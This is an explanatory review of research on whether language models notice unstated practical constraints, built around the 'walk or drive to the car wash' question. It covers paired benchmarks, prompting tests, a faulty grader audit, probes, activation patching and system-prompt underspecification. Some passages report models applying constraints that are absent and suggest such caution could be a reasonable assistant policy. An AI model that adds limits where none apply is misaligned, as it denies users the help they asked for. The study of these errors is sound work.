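| What the constraint concerns | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% |
| Scope | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa home | 91.0% |
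| Validity | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |

Presence was the hardest category for 12 of the 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 91% of these prompts, GPT-5.4 on 61% and Llama 4 Scout on 29%. GPT-OSS-120B was right on only 32%, even though it got every phrasing of the car wash question right in the distance experiment, so performance on one well-known question is evidently a poor guide to how a model handles others of the same type.

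Reporting bias could help explain why presence is so hard, since people are more likely to write about things that caused them trouble, such as a closed shop or a sofa that was too heavy. The benchmark can't test this explanation, and the cues may also be responsible. Presence constraints came only with cues about nearness or efficiency, and nearness cues were the hardest for the models overall. Accuracy also varied with the strength of the cue. On 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, it rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 84.3% with a weak one.

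The models averaged 73.9% accuracy on the rewrites without a constraint. GPT-OSS-120B was the worst of the 14 models when the constraint applied and the second best when it didn't, as expected of a model that leans toward the easy option. Claude Opus 4.6 leaned the other way, scoring 89% with the constraint and 63% without it. But the rewrites often changed more than the constraint. Only 4 of 100 pairs the researchers checked met the standard they later set for a close match, and the two versions differed in length by about ten words on average. Those other changes could explain some of the difference in accuracy.

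### Pairs that differ by a word or two

CORE-100, the third study in *The Model Says Walk*, has 100 pairs with much smaller edits. One pair changes only "couch" to "lamp", which matters because a person can carry a lamp home but not a couch. The median edit changes two words or word pieces, and the questions in a pair differ in length by at most two words.

Li and colleagues had 22 trained annotators check the answers. Five of them rated each version of each scenario without seeing its counterpart. A pair qualified only if at least four of the five agreed on the action and the preferred action differed between the two versions. Two further checks had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed and that the wording was natural enough. Of 141 candidates, 100 passed. The researchers finalised each batch of questions before showing it to any model, and they chose the main analysis in advance.

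In July 2026, they put each question to ten models seven times, as a choice between two labeled options.

| Model | p_A | p_R | Selectivity | p_A on presence questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
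| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 | not listed |

All ten models applied absent constraints more often than they missed real ones, so plain accuracy overstated each model's paired score, by 4 to 11 points. When the models erred, they usually chose the same action in both versions of a pair. Going by each model's most common answer, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action in both versions of 19 pairs and never missed a real constraint. Llama 4 Scout chose the constrained action both times in 39 pairs and the other action both times in 19. Only one model got both versions of a pair wrong, and it did so on only one pair.

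Models again missed constraints most often in the presence category, where the average p_A was 0.73, against 0.92 or more in the other four. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, the average model said to drive only 46% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, answered every presence question correctly. The category had only 16 scenarios, and the comparison was not part of the planned analysis, but the same pattern had already appeared in HOB.

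The ranking near the top is less certain than it looks in the table, because the margins of error of the best five models overlap. The gap between the human raters and each of DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 is also within the margin of error. DeepSeek V4 Pro was slightly more selective than the raters. The human figure needs caution too, because only questions on which the raters agreed went into the test. People who had played no part in the selection would probably agree less.

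Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of error equal weight, which may not suit everyone who asks for advice. Driving 50 meters to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but walking to a car wash to have the car washed means going home to get it. If missing a real constraint counted twice as much as applying an absent one, Claude Opus 4.6 would rank above DeepSeek R1. At about ten times as much, it would tie with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6's tendency to choose the careful option is a fault in a test of understanding, but it could be a reasonable policy for an assistant whose mistakes in one direction are much more serious.

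Li and colleagues also tried stating the missing fact, for example that the couch was far too heavy to carry. The models that had missed the most constraints gained the most. Llama 4 Scout's p_A rose from 0.80 to 0.97, and GPT-OSS-120B's rose from 0.87 to 0.98. Adding an irrelevant clause of similar length, about the couch's gray cover, made almost no difference. These models could evidently use the fact once it was stated. The result doesn't settle whether they had already learned it, since the same clause could prompt one model to use a fact it had learned and supply that fact to a model that hadn't.

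### Prompts tested on both versions

Li and colleagues then tried to improve four of the models by placing one of three instructions before each question. The instructions were to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal required, or to break the goal into steps or resources. This gave twelve planned comparisons, one for each model with each instruction.

Only one of the twelve estimates showed a reliable improvement after correction for the number of tests. In that case, the instruction to break down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity, which was already among the best, by 0.04. Six of the estimates were negative. The same instruction lowered GPT-OSS-120B's p_A by 5 points, so the model missed more real constraints.

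In a fourth instruction, they told the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. They analyzed this instruction separately because it gives away much of the test. On DeepSeek R1, it raised p_R by 31 points and lowered selectivity from 0.84 to 0.53, while p_A hardly changed. The instruction would have seemed harmless in a test with only constrained questions.

In contrast to these results, Jo found large gains in tests without matched questions, as did Wu and colleagues. Some of those gains may reflect a general shift toward caution. In Jo's follow-up, a newer model with the STAR framework alone answered "drive" in all 100 trials.

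However, the lack of improvement on CORE-100 doesn't prove that caution explains those gains. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a p_A of 1.00 and could improve only by reducing p_R, whereas Jo's model started from zero. GPT-5.4 had room to improve, because it chose correctly on fewer than half of the presence questions, such as the car wash one. Each of the three planned instructions raised its overall p_A by 0.4 points. Since it was already right on all the other constrained questions, this means a gain of only 2 or 3 points on the presence questions. The small effect on GPT-5.4 is therefore stronger evidence against these instructions than Claude's results are.

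The answer format could be part of the reason. CORE-100 requires the model to give its choice on the first line of its reply, so a model that doesn't reason before replying has to choose before it lists any conditions or breaks down any goal. In early work on chain-of-thought, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning written after an answer brings little benefit. The only reliable gain on CORE-100 was with DeepSeek R1, which does reason first, though GPT-OSS-120B also reasons first and got worse. Jo's framework made the model write down the task before it recommended anything.

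Telling GPT-5.4 to list necessary conditions raised the share of HOB's 500 prompts that it got right every time from 65.8% to 74.8%. It improved by 11 points on the constrained questions and by 12 on the rewrites without a constraint, so it didn't simply become more cautious on HOB. Li and colleagues nevertheless present this as a gain that disappears under paired scoring. They acknowledge that HOB and CORE-100 differ in their pairs, format and scoring, and that they can't say which difference matters.

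Llama 4 Scout is a better example of a misleading total. With the same instruction, its overall score on HOB rose from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its score on the constrained questions fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The whole improvement came from questions without a constraint. The instruction had made the model worse at noticing constraints, but anyone who looked only at the total would have concluded that it helped.

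On CORE-100, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice among the planned instructions. With no added instruction, selectivity ranged from 0.41 to 0.88 across the ten models, while none of the planned instructions changed any model's selectivity by more than 0.06. This doesn't isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in much more than their data. A different instruction might also work better. Jo's framework is an obvious candidate, but nobody in these studies tried it on the gift card question.

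### A grader that knows about the constraint

Testing both versions can still give the wrong result if the grading is faulty. Many researchers have a model grade the answers and tell it what each question is meant to test. Li and colleagues tested how this affects paired questions by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers whose choices they already knew.

The grader was tested with two sets of instructions. The first gave it only the question, the correct answer and the reply, and its grades matched the known choices in all 480 cases. The second also described the scenario's hidden constraint (for example, that a drive-through requires a vehicle), using the same description for both versions of a pair. With the second set, the grader was still right on all 360 answers to questions where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of the 96 correct answers wrong where the constraint was absent.

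Of the 120 answers to questions without the constraint, 80% were correct, but the grader accepted fewer than 1%. A researcher who relied on those grades would conclude that the models almost never set a constraint aside. The grader made the mistake the questions were supposed to detect, because it enforced a rule where the rule didn't apply. This also shows how a prompt can make a model's judgement worse by supplying a fact that is generally true but irrelevant to the case.

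HOB's grader had better information because its instructions identified the questions where the constraint had been removed. But two people who regraded a sample agreed with it less on those questions (87% and 75% of the time) than on the rest (89% to 97%). The HOB figures for questions without a constraint are therefore less reliable than those for questions with one. CORE-100 avoids this problem in its main results because a simple program reads the chosen letter.

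### Where current models stand

Most tests of common sense still score each question on its own. *BrainBench*, from March 2026, has 100 brainteasers in 20 categories, such as questions with a false premise and advice to use a broken device. In one, a user whose internet is down must choose between googling a solution and calling the provider. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, got 80.3% right, and GPT-4o got 39.7%.

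The category closest to the car wash question was one of the two hardest, with an average of 40%. One question is whether to walk or drive when returning a rental car to an agency across the street, and another is whether to walk or sail to a dock to get a boat repaired. A model that always chose the vehicle would get both right. A paired question might be whether to walk or drive to the same rental agency to pick up a forgotten umbrella.

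Extended thinking raised the overall scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by only about 3 points. In the category with the rental car, GPT-5.4 gained 13 points and Claude lost 7, but the samples are tiny. The text of *BrainBench* gives ten runs per question, while its totals of 300 answers to 100 questions correspond to three. With five questions per category and three runs of each, Claude's loss is one answer out of 15. Three questions never received a correct answer from any model, and because the study had no human comparison group, it is hard to know whether the models share a blind spot or the questions are unclear.

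A single model's scores on similar questions vary considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 without extended thinking correctly answered 73% of the questions in the *BrainBench* category with the rental car, 81% of HOB's presence questions and 100% of CORE-100's. It also answered "drive" every time in Wunderlich's test. The questions differ in wording and format, and the samples are small, so none of these figures is the model's true level of common sense.

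SimpleBench has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, each with six options. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, each model answers every question five times and its score is the average. The standard prompt describes the model as an expert at reasoning and instructs it to think step by step and give the most realistic answer. A fixed preference for one kind of action helps a model less with six options than in a choice between walking and driving.

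SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports a human average of 83.7%. Of the first 13 models tested, the best, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 41.7%. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led the benchmark with 76.4%. In June 2026, Mikhail Doroshenko listed Claude Fable as the new leader with 81.9%, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro with 79.6%.

Models have since scored above the human average. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) records Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro at 86.5% on the leaderboard of September 8, 2026, so the title of SimpleBench's own page is out of date, at least for this comparison. The human average comes from nine people who answered 25 questions each. Even if their roughly 225 answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points either way, so the models' 3-point lead is best read as rough equality with those nine people.

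The prompt stayed the same during the rise from 41.7% to 86.6%, apart from a small change for some of OpenAI's reasoning models. The improvement must therefore come mainly from the models, including their training and the reasoning they do before answering. SimpleBench's makers also wrote a prompt to get the best performance out of some earlier models, but it helped only slightly.

A score of 86.6% on SimpleBench doesn't measure how selectively these newer models apply constraints. Several models scored above 96% in plain accuracy on CORE-100 but still applied an absent constraint in 12% to 19% of cases. The paired results are from July 2026 and don't include Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, which may well do better.

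### Learning the answer from the internet

A model trained after February 2026 may have read the car wash question along with its answer. According to Jo, a Hacker News discussion of the question drew 943 comments, and a programmer published a set of tests based on it. A correct answer from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence of judgement than it was when the question was new.

Kévin posted the question on February 15, and Wunderlich's test of 53 models came out four days later. That is too short a time to train and release a model on new text, so the five models that chose "drive" every time could hardly have learned the answer from discussion of the question. Their training data may have included older riddles with a similar trick, but at least some models could answer the question before it became famous.

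Paired questions give some protection against memorized answers. A model that had only learned to connect car washes with driving would also answer "drive" when asked about the gift card, so its p_R would rise along with its p_A. Li and colleagues note that contamination could inflate p_A and that paired scoring only partly corrects for this. CORE-100 probably doesn't contain the viral question, because the car wash and gift card scenario appears to be among the candidates that failed the human checks. But Li and colleagues are publishing all their pairs with the preferred answers, and a future model trained on that text could learn both halves of each pair.

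## Measurements inside the model

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge it needed. A model that says to walk to the car wash may not have learned that the car has to be there, or its internal activity may reflect that fact but the short distance has more influence on the answer. Researchers can use open models, whose weights anyone can download, to investigate which explanation is right. They can read the probability of each possible next word, record the numbers that one layer passes to the next, and change those numbers while the model is running.

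### Sentence probabilities and prompted answers

The simplest method uses only probabilities. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, gave models the words "The archer released the" and checked whether they gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview". They then asked the models which of the two words was more likely to come next. For pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they also compared the sentences' probabilities with the models' answers when asked which sentence was better.

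Across six models, the most advanced of which were versions of GPT-3.5, the direct comparison nearly always gave the best score. The two methods also often differed on individual items. In an earlier draft by Hu and Levy, *Prompt-based methods may underestimate large language models' linguistic generalizations*, the correlations between them were as high as 0.79 for predicting the next word but only 0.20 to 0.24 for judging whole sentences. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a prompted question can't establish that a model lacks the knowledge.

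Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, made a similar comparison for everyday plausibility, which is closer to common sense. They tested three base models with 7 billion weights and the post-trained version of each. The models gave sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher" 93% to 97% of the time. When both events were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", the models gave the more plausible sentence the higher probability only 71% to 82% of the time.

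Prompting gave erratic results. Two of the three model families did no better than chance with any prompt. The post-trained Mistral model scored 84% on the nanny pairs with a prompt that showed both sentences, above the 73% from its probabilities. With a prompt that showed one sentence at a time, it scored 50%, the same as guessing. Someone who tried only the second prompt might have concluded that the model lacked information about who usually tutors whom.

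Probabilities are also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because they depend partly on how common the words are. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) designed the test in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* to limit this problem. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who then turns left or right. "The piano is right of Ali" should be more probable after a left turn, and "The piano is left of Ali" after a right turn. Each sentence fits only one of the two contexts, so its general frequency doesn't reveal the answer. All 20 open models scored below people overall, and their accuracy still varied with surface features such as word frequency, which had little or no effect on people.

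The advantage of probabilities has since shrunk, and in some large models it has reversed. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models on grammar. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights scored higher when measured by probabilities, and larger ones scored higher when prompted. Both methods were accurate, but they agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For example, two methods that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of items if their errors were unrelated, and a kappa of 0.25 would raise that to only 86.5%.

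Song and colleagues also found no evidence that a model's prompted answers reflected its own probabilities better than they reflected those of a nearly identical model. They infer that the knowledge behind prompted answers is real but distinct from the knowledge that sets sentence probabilities.

Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, found that probabilities can do much worse than prompting on a test of emphasis. If Phil gave a book to a senator and someone asks who got it, "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is a good answer and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is odd. All 17 models beat chance when measured by probabilities, but the larger Gemma 4 models were much more accurate when prompted to choose between the two sentences. Pasternak attributes this to models seldom writing emphasized words unprompted, which makes both sentences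 improbable whatever the model knows. As this explanation predicts, when random symbols replaced the capitals and other usual markers of emphasis, accuracy by probabilities fell by a larger proportion than accuracy by prompting.

None of these studies covered hidden constraints. The scores for "walk" and "drive" at different distances, described earlier, are also probabilities, but they measure answers to a question. A direct test would compare the probabilities of sentences such as "He drove to the car wash to get his car cleaned" and "He walked to the car wash to get his car cleaned". A model that assigned a higher probability to the first would have learned what people usually do, but it might still fail to use that knowledge when giving advice.

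### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers at each layer). To look for the car wash constraint, the researcher runs the model on many prompts, some with a hidden constraint and some without, and saves the hidden state at the last token of each. The probe then learns one weight for each number in the list, plus a constant:

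probe score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*

Here *h*₁, *h*₂, … are the numbers in the hidden state. The probe predicts that the constraint is present if the score is positive and absent if it is negative. In an invented example with two numbers, the hidden state is (3, 1) for getting the car washed and (1, 2) for buying a gift card. A probe that subtracts the second number from the first gives scores of 2 and −1, so it classifies both correctly. Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can easily fit the training prompts by luck. The researcher therefore measures accuracy on prompts that weren't used to train the probe.

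High probe accuracy means that the hidden states differ consistently between the two groups of prompts. That difference may be unrelated to the constraint, and the model's later layers may not use it even though the probe, which is separate from the model, does.

### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a hidden state affects the answer. It has four steps.

1. Run the model on a donor prompt, such as the car wash question with the added sentence "The car has to be at the car wash", and save the hidden state at one layer.
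2. Run the model on the ordinary question and record how strongly it prefers "drive" to "walk".
3. Run the ordinary question again, but replace the hidden state at that layer with the donor's.
4. Let the remaining layers finish the calculation, and see how far the preference has moved.

Liu and Chu ran a related intervention that forced the hidden states of two wordings to match. A good patching experiment also applies the donor state to a question without the constraint, such as the one about the gift card. If the patch increases the likelihood of "drive" by the same amount there, it has only made the model favor driving in general.

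Researchers often measure the preference in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm:

gap = ln(probability of the right answer) − ln(probability of the tempting answer)

The odds in favor of the right answer are *e* to the power of the gap, where *e* is about 2.718. A gap of 0 nats means even odds, 1 nat means about 2.7 to 1, and 3 nats means about 20 to 1.

### The routing study

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues used both methods on two open models, Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B. Each of their 100 scenarios had a version with the constraint and a version without it. The probes distinguished the two versions with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. Li and colleagues put all versions of a scenario in the same set, either training or test, so a probe couldn't succeed by memorizing the scenario.

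Higher probe scores were only weakly correlated with a stronger preference for the right answer (0.125 for Qwen3-14B and 0.224 for GPT-OSS-20B). This is the main basis for calling the failure one of routing. On this view, the model represents the constraint, but the signal doesn't reliably reach the part of the calculation that determines the answer.

For the patching test, the donor was a version of each question that stated the constraint.

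| Model and question | Gap before patching | Gap after patching | Odds of the right answer, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, constraint present | 1.40 | 7.78 | 4 to 1, then 2,400 to 1 |
| Qwen3-14B, constraint absent | 1.66 | 0.82 | 5.3 to 1, then 2.3 to 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint present | 0.49 | 0.42 | 1.6 to 1, then 1.5 to 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, constraint absent | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.05 to 1, then 1.08 to 1 |

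The shift of 6.4 nats in Qwen3-14B multiplied the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, the shift of −0.07 nats reduced them by about 7%, a negligible change in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-14B can use the constraint once the signal is strong enough, and that GPT-OSS-20B is a clear case of routing failure.

### What the probes may have detected

The two versions of each scenario differ in wording, so a probe could tell them apart without any inference about constraints. The items came from HOB, the group's looser benchmark, whose paired versions often differ in length and other details besides the constraint. If the rewritten questions tended to be longer, or often mentioned picking something up, a probe could learn those differences and apply them to new scenarios.

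The results by layer make it a serious possibility that the probe for GPT-OSS-20B was detecting which words are in the prompt, rather than something the model had inferred. At the very start of the network, before the last token has drawn on the rest of the text, the probe scored 56%, close to guessing. It reached 82% by layer 2 and 87.5%, almost its final level, by layer 4. The model certainly collects information about the words in the prompt that early, and it could conceivably also infer that a car has to be at a car wash. The probe for Qwen3-14B improved more gradually, from 77% at layer 2 to 85% at layer 11 and 94.5% at layer 27, which makes it more plausible that it detected something the model worked out.

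If a probe detects only wording, its score should have little to do with the model's decision, so the weak correlations fit this explanation as well as they fit a routing failure. A classifier trained on word counts or prompt length would have shown how much accuracy is possible from wording alone, but the paper reports no such comparison.

The group later made better material for this test, the validated CORE-100 set in *The Model Says Walk*, whose pairs differ by only a word or two. The set in the routing study has a nearly identical name, CORE100, but the study's data are from May 2026, before the validated set was complete, and its scores closely match those from HOB.

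| Share of answers correct | HOB | Routing study | Validated CORE-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, constraint present | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, constraint absent | 63% | 60% | 82% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, constraint present | 71% | 69% | 87% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, constraint absent | 87% | 87% | 76% |

The choice of items also affects how *The Model Says Walk* divides models into those that apply constraints too often and those that apply them too rarely. It puts GPT-OSS-120B in the second group, but on the validated pairs the model applied absent constraints more often than it missed real ones. Li and colleagues call probing and patching on such pairs a natural next step. A probe not trained on the couch scenario would have to separate "couch" from "lamp", which is hard to do from length or general phrasing.

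### What the patching establishes

The result for Qwen3-14B is stronger evidence than the probe, because the model's own preference changed. If the donor state had carried only the answer "drive", it should have pushed the gift card question toward driving about as much as the car wash question. Its effect was much smaller on the gift card question, where the constraint was absent, though it still cut the odds of the right answer by more than half.

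However, whoever wrote the donor prompt supplied the missing fact by stating the constraint, so Kambhampati's objection to leading prompts applies here too. The patch shows that Qwen3-14B can use the information in a state produced by a prompt that states the fact, but it is weak evidence about whether the model had inferred the fact from the ordinary question. A better donor would be a differently worded version of the question that the model answered correctly without being told the fact.

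The average gap for Qwen3-14B also favored the right answer before any patching, at odds of about 4 to 1, so part of the increase to 2,400 to 1 could come from greater confidence in answers that were already right. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers became right, which would be a better measure of the repair. It also mentions a control that shuffles donor states between scenarios, but gives no result. If a state from the couch question had helped just as much with the car wash, the patch would have carried a general signal to be careful.

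Patching may have failed in GPT-OSS-20B because the relevant information was at other tokens or spread across several layers, which is a simpler explanation than broken routing. When the prompt stated the constraint, the model's written answers improved from 76.5% correct to 94.1%, so the stated fact did affect its decisions. Copying the donor's hidden state at the last token of layer 20 must have missed whatever produced that improvement. Li and colleagues acknowledge that patching more than one layer might succeed.

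The experiment may also have measured this model's preference too early. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons before it answers, but the gap was measured at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. For questions without the constraint, the average odds at that point were almost even, yet 87% of the written answers were right, so the model evidently made much of its decision later.

### The prompting results

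In the same paper, Li and colleagues gave ten models four kinds of instruction, including to think step by step and to list the conditions that the goal requires. Averaged over the models, each instruction raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points when the constraint was present and lowered accuracy by 42 to 48 points when it was absent. The researchers conclude that prompts make models more cautious in general and can't repair the routing.

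The forced-choice study tested similar instructions on four of the same models and found no losses that large. The figures below are for the instruction to think step by step.

| Loss of accuracy when the constraint is absent | Routing study | Forced-choice study |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 points | 1 point |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57 points | 1 point |
| GPT-5.4 | 47 points | 0 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 64 points | −1 point (a slight gain) |

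The items and answer formats differ, but a difference this large suggests a fault in the measurement. Qwen3-32B graded all 208,000 answers in the routing study. The forced-choice study used a program to read the chosen letter, and its audit found that a grader told about the constraint rejected nearly every correct answer to versions without it. If the grader in the prompting runs had the original constraint in its instructions for both versions, it could have created most of the reported harm. The paper doesn't specify what the grader was told in those runs, so this is a conjecture.

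In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied how many tokens four models could use for thinking. They report that thinking made all four far more likely to apply a constraint that was absent. But DeepSeek R1 always reasons and, as they note, has no setting for how much, so its results should have matched those from its ordinary runs. They did match when the constraint was present, with accuracy of 83% to 86%, against 85% in the ordinary runs. When the constraint was absent, accuracy was only 17% to 20%, against 76% in the ordinary runs. More thinking can't explain that drop, because the model's thinking hadn't changed. On the questions where the constraint was absent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 1% and 4% at three of the four settings, and its fourth score is listed as −2%, which is impossible.

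The paper argues that prompts fail because every instruction works by making the model mention the constraint, whether or not it applies. But an answer counted as mentioning the constraint if it shared two content words with a description of it, so "Walk to the car wash" could count as mentioning that the car must be at the car wash. The forced-choice results are therefore a better guide to the effects of these instructions, and they suggest that most instructions make little difference either way.

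### From patching to repair

Most earlier patching work dealt with recalling facts or simple symbolic tasks. In 2022, for example, Kevin Meng and colleagues located factual associations in GPT models and edited the weights to change them. Practical judgement is harder to edit, because the car has to be present for a wash or new tires but not for a gift card. A successful edit would have to change the answer to "drive" for the wash and the tires and leave it as "walk" for the gift card.

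Li and colleagues suggest training a gate to decide for each question whether to apply the patch, but they haven't built one. The gate would need a signal that tracks the constraint itself. If their probes have mostly learned differences in wording, a gate based on them would fail on questions worded in a new way.

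## Prompts as specifications: experiments and deployed systems

Developers who build products on a language model specify its behavior in a system prompt, since they usually can't retrain it or patch its hidden states. No prompt covers everything. A prompt is underspecified if it leaves out requirements that its author would want met. For example, a prompt for a travel assistant might set a friendly tone and forbid bookings but never mention visas, because its author expects the model to fill that gap as a sensible employee would.

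### Requirements left unstated

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill such gaps. They chose three tasks (explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions) and drew up 20 plausible requirements for each. Some came from published prompts, and others from GPT-4o, which listed likely failures and reviewed the outputs of smaller models. They kept a requirement if at least one of three annotators thought it important.

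Each test prompt stated only ten of a task's 20 requirements, rotated so that every requirement appeared equally often. A script or a language model checked the outputs against the requirements. On a sample, the language model's checks agreed with people's 95.6% of the time.

Leaving a requirement out of the prompt lowered the rate at which outputs met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points across Llama-3.3-70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini. The effect varied widely. One requirement lost 93.1 points, but in 41.1% of cases the outputs still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. They reached that level most often for format requirements, such as starting with a summary (70.7% of cases), and least often for requirements that apply only in some situations, such as warning travelers about the weather (22.9%). A hidden constraint is similar because it matters only for some errands and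 the model has to take it into account without being told to.

The 41.1% figure isn't a score for common sense, though, because the list of requirements includes both matters of taste and facts that any good adviser would raise. A traveler's need for a visa is such a fact, but no amount of everyday knowledge would reveal whether a company wants analogies in its explanations of code.

Developers don't seem to know which requirements they need to state. The models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from existing prompts even when the prompt didn't state them. Yang and colleagues suggest that post-training has taught models the most common preferences, especially about format.

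If so, the next round of post-training can change them. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions each of GPT-4o and Llama's 70-billion-parameter model. Most results stayed the same or improved between versions, but 22.9% got worse. Accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of the requirements that the prompt didn't state, nearly twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim and 14% less likely to mention customer support. A developer who had never written those requirements down would have had no test for them and might have learned of the change only from customers.

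### The cost of stating everything

Yang and colleagues also tested writing every requirement into the prompt as a remedy. When a prompt stated a single requirement, outputs met it 98.7% of the time on average. When it stated 19, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B.

The effect on whole responses could be much larger. If a model met each of 19 requirements 98.7% of the time, independently of the others, 78% of its responses would meet all 19 (0.987^19). At 85.0%, only about 5% would. Real failures probably cluster in the same responses, which would make the true share higher, but a developer who saw "85% accuracy" could easily overestimate how many responses met every requirement.

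Some requirements conflicted, such as making a product description easy to skim and following other formatting rules. But large losses also occurred without any obvious conflict. GPT-4o's rate of using analogies and examples fell by 81.3% when the prompt contained many other requirements. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a limited ability to follow many instructions at once.

They propose a program that revises the prompt using a separate check for each requirement. One version rewrites the whole prompt several times and keeps the rewrite whose outputs pass the most checks. Another searches for the best subset of requirements to state, dropping those the model meets anyway. Starting from Llama prompts with 19 requirements, the rewriting version raised accuracy by 5.8 points and the subset search by 3.8. The subset search also shortened the prompts by more than 40%. Both versions improved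 the product descriptions by about 8 points and the travel advice by less than 1.

The programs need a list of requirements and a reliable check for each, so they can't find a requirement that nobody has thought of. The best subset also depends on the model's defaults, so a developer would have to repeat the search after a model update. The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones probably handle long lists better.

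### Long and conflicting instructions

Other researchers have tested much longer lists of instructions. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, the follow-up to Jo's car wash experiment, reviews several of these studies. In one, Jaroslawicz and colleagues (2025) gave 20 leading models up to 500 instructions at once, each requiring a particular keyword. The best models followed 68% of the instructions when given all 500. Some models were nearly perfect up to a threshold and then dropped sharply, while others declined from the start. The models also tended to follow earlier instructions more often. In 2026, Purpura and colleagues found that some models favor instructions at the start of a prompt and others favor those at the end.

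That test isolates the effect of the number of instructions, because including a keyword takes no judgement. Di Maio and Gozzi (2025) instead combined six language tasks in one prompt. One small model, Qwen3 4B, lost 3.7% of its performance, but Gemma 3 4B lost 38.8%. Gemma's accuracy at recognizing emotions fell from 31.1% to 1.5%, while performance fell less on tasks that depended on the structure of a text. If practical judgement is affected in the same way as emotion recognition, a crowded prompt could damage it while the assistant still followed every formatting rule.

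Instructions can also contradict each other, and developers generally want those in the system prompt to prevail over a user's. Geng and colleagues (2025) tested six models with conflicting instructions about format. GPT-4o followed the higher-priority instruction only 63.8% of the time, even when the prompt emphasized it. Appeals to authority, expertise or majority opinion influenced the models more than whether an instruction came from the system prompt or the user. Wallace and colleagues (2024) reported that models treat all sources of instructions alike unless developers train them to do otherwise. When models do give a system prompt priority, then, it is largely because of post-training.

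### Jo's 60-line prompt

Jo's interview-coaching program, InterviewMate, once answered "drive" to the car wash question, but in March 2026 it answered "walk". In between, Jo had added rules about style, length and the exact use of numbers, and the system prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. It still included the STAR framework (Situation, Task, Action, Result).

Jo tested this long prompt on Claude Sonnet 4.6 with two user profiles, one for a candidate applying to Anthropic and a default one for a candidate applying to OpenAI. Jo compared the prompt with the ten-line STAR prompt from the first study.

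| System prompt | Answered "drive" | Stated that the car had to be there |
|---|---|---|
| Ten lines with STAR | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 60 lines with STAR, default profile | 6 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| 60 lines with STAR, Anthropic profile | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Jo's explanation is that other lines in the long prompt, such as "Lead with specifics", made the model answer before it had reasoned. For example, one reply in a separate manual test began "Short answer: Walk", went through the four STAR headings, noted that the car had to be at the car wash to get washed, and ended by recommending driving.

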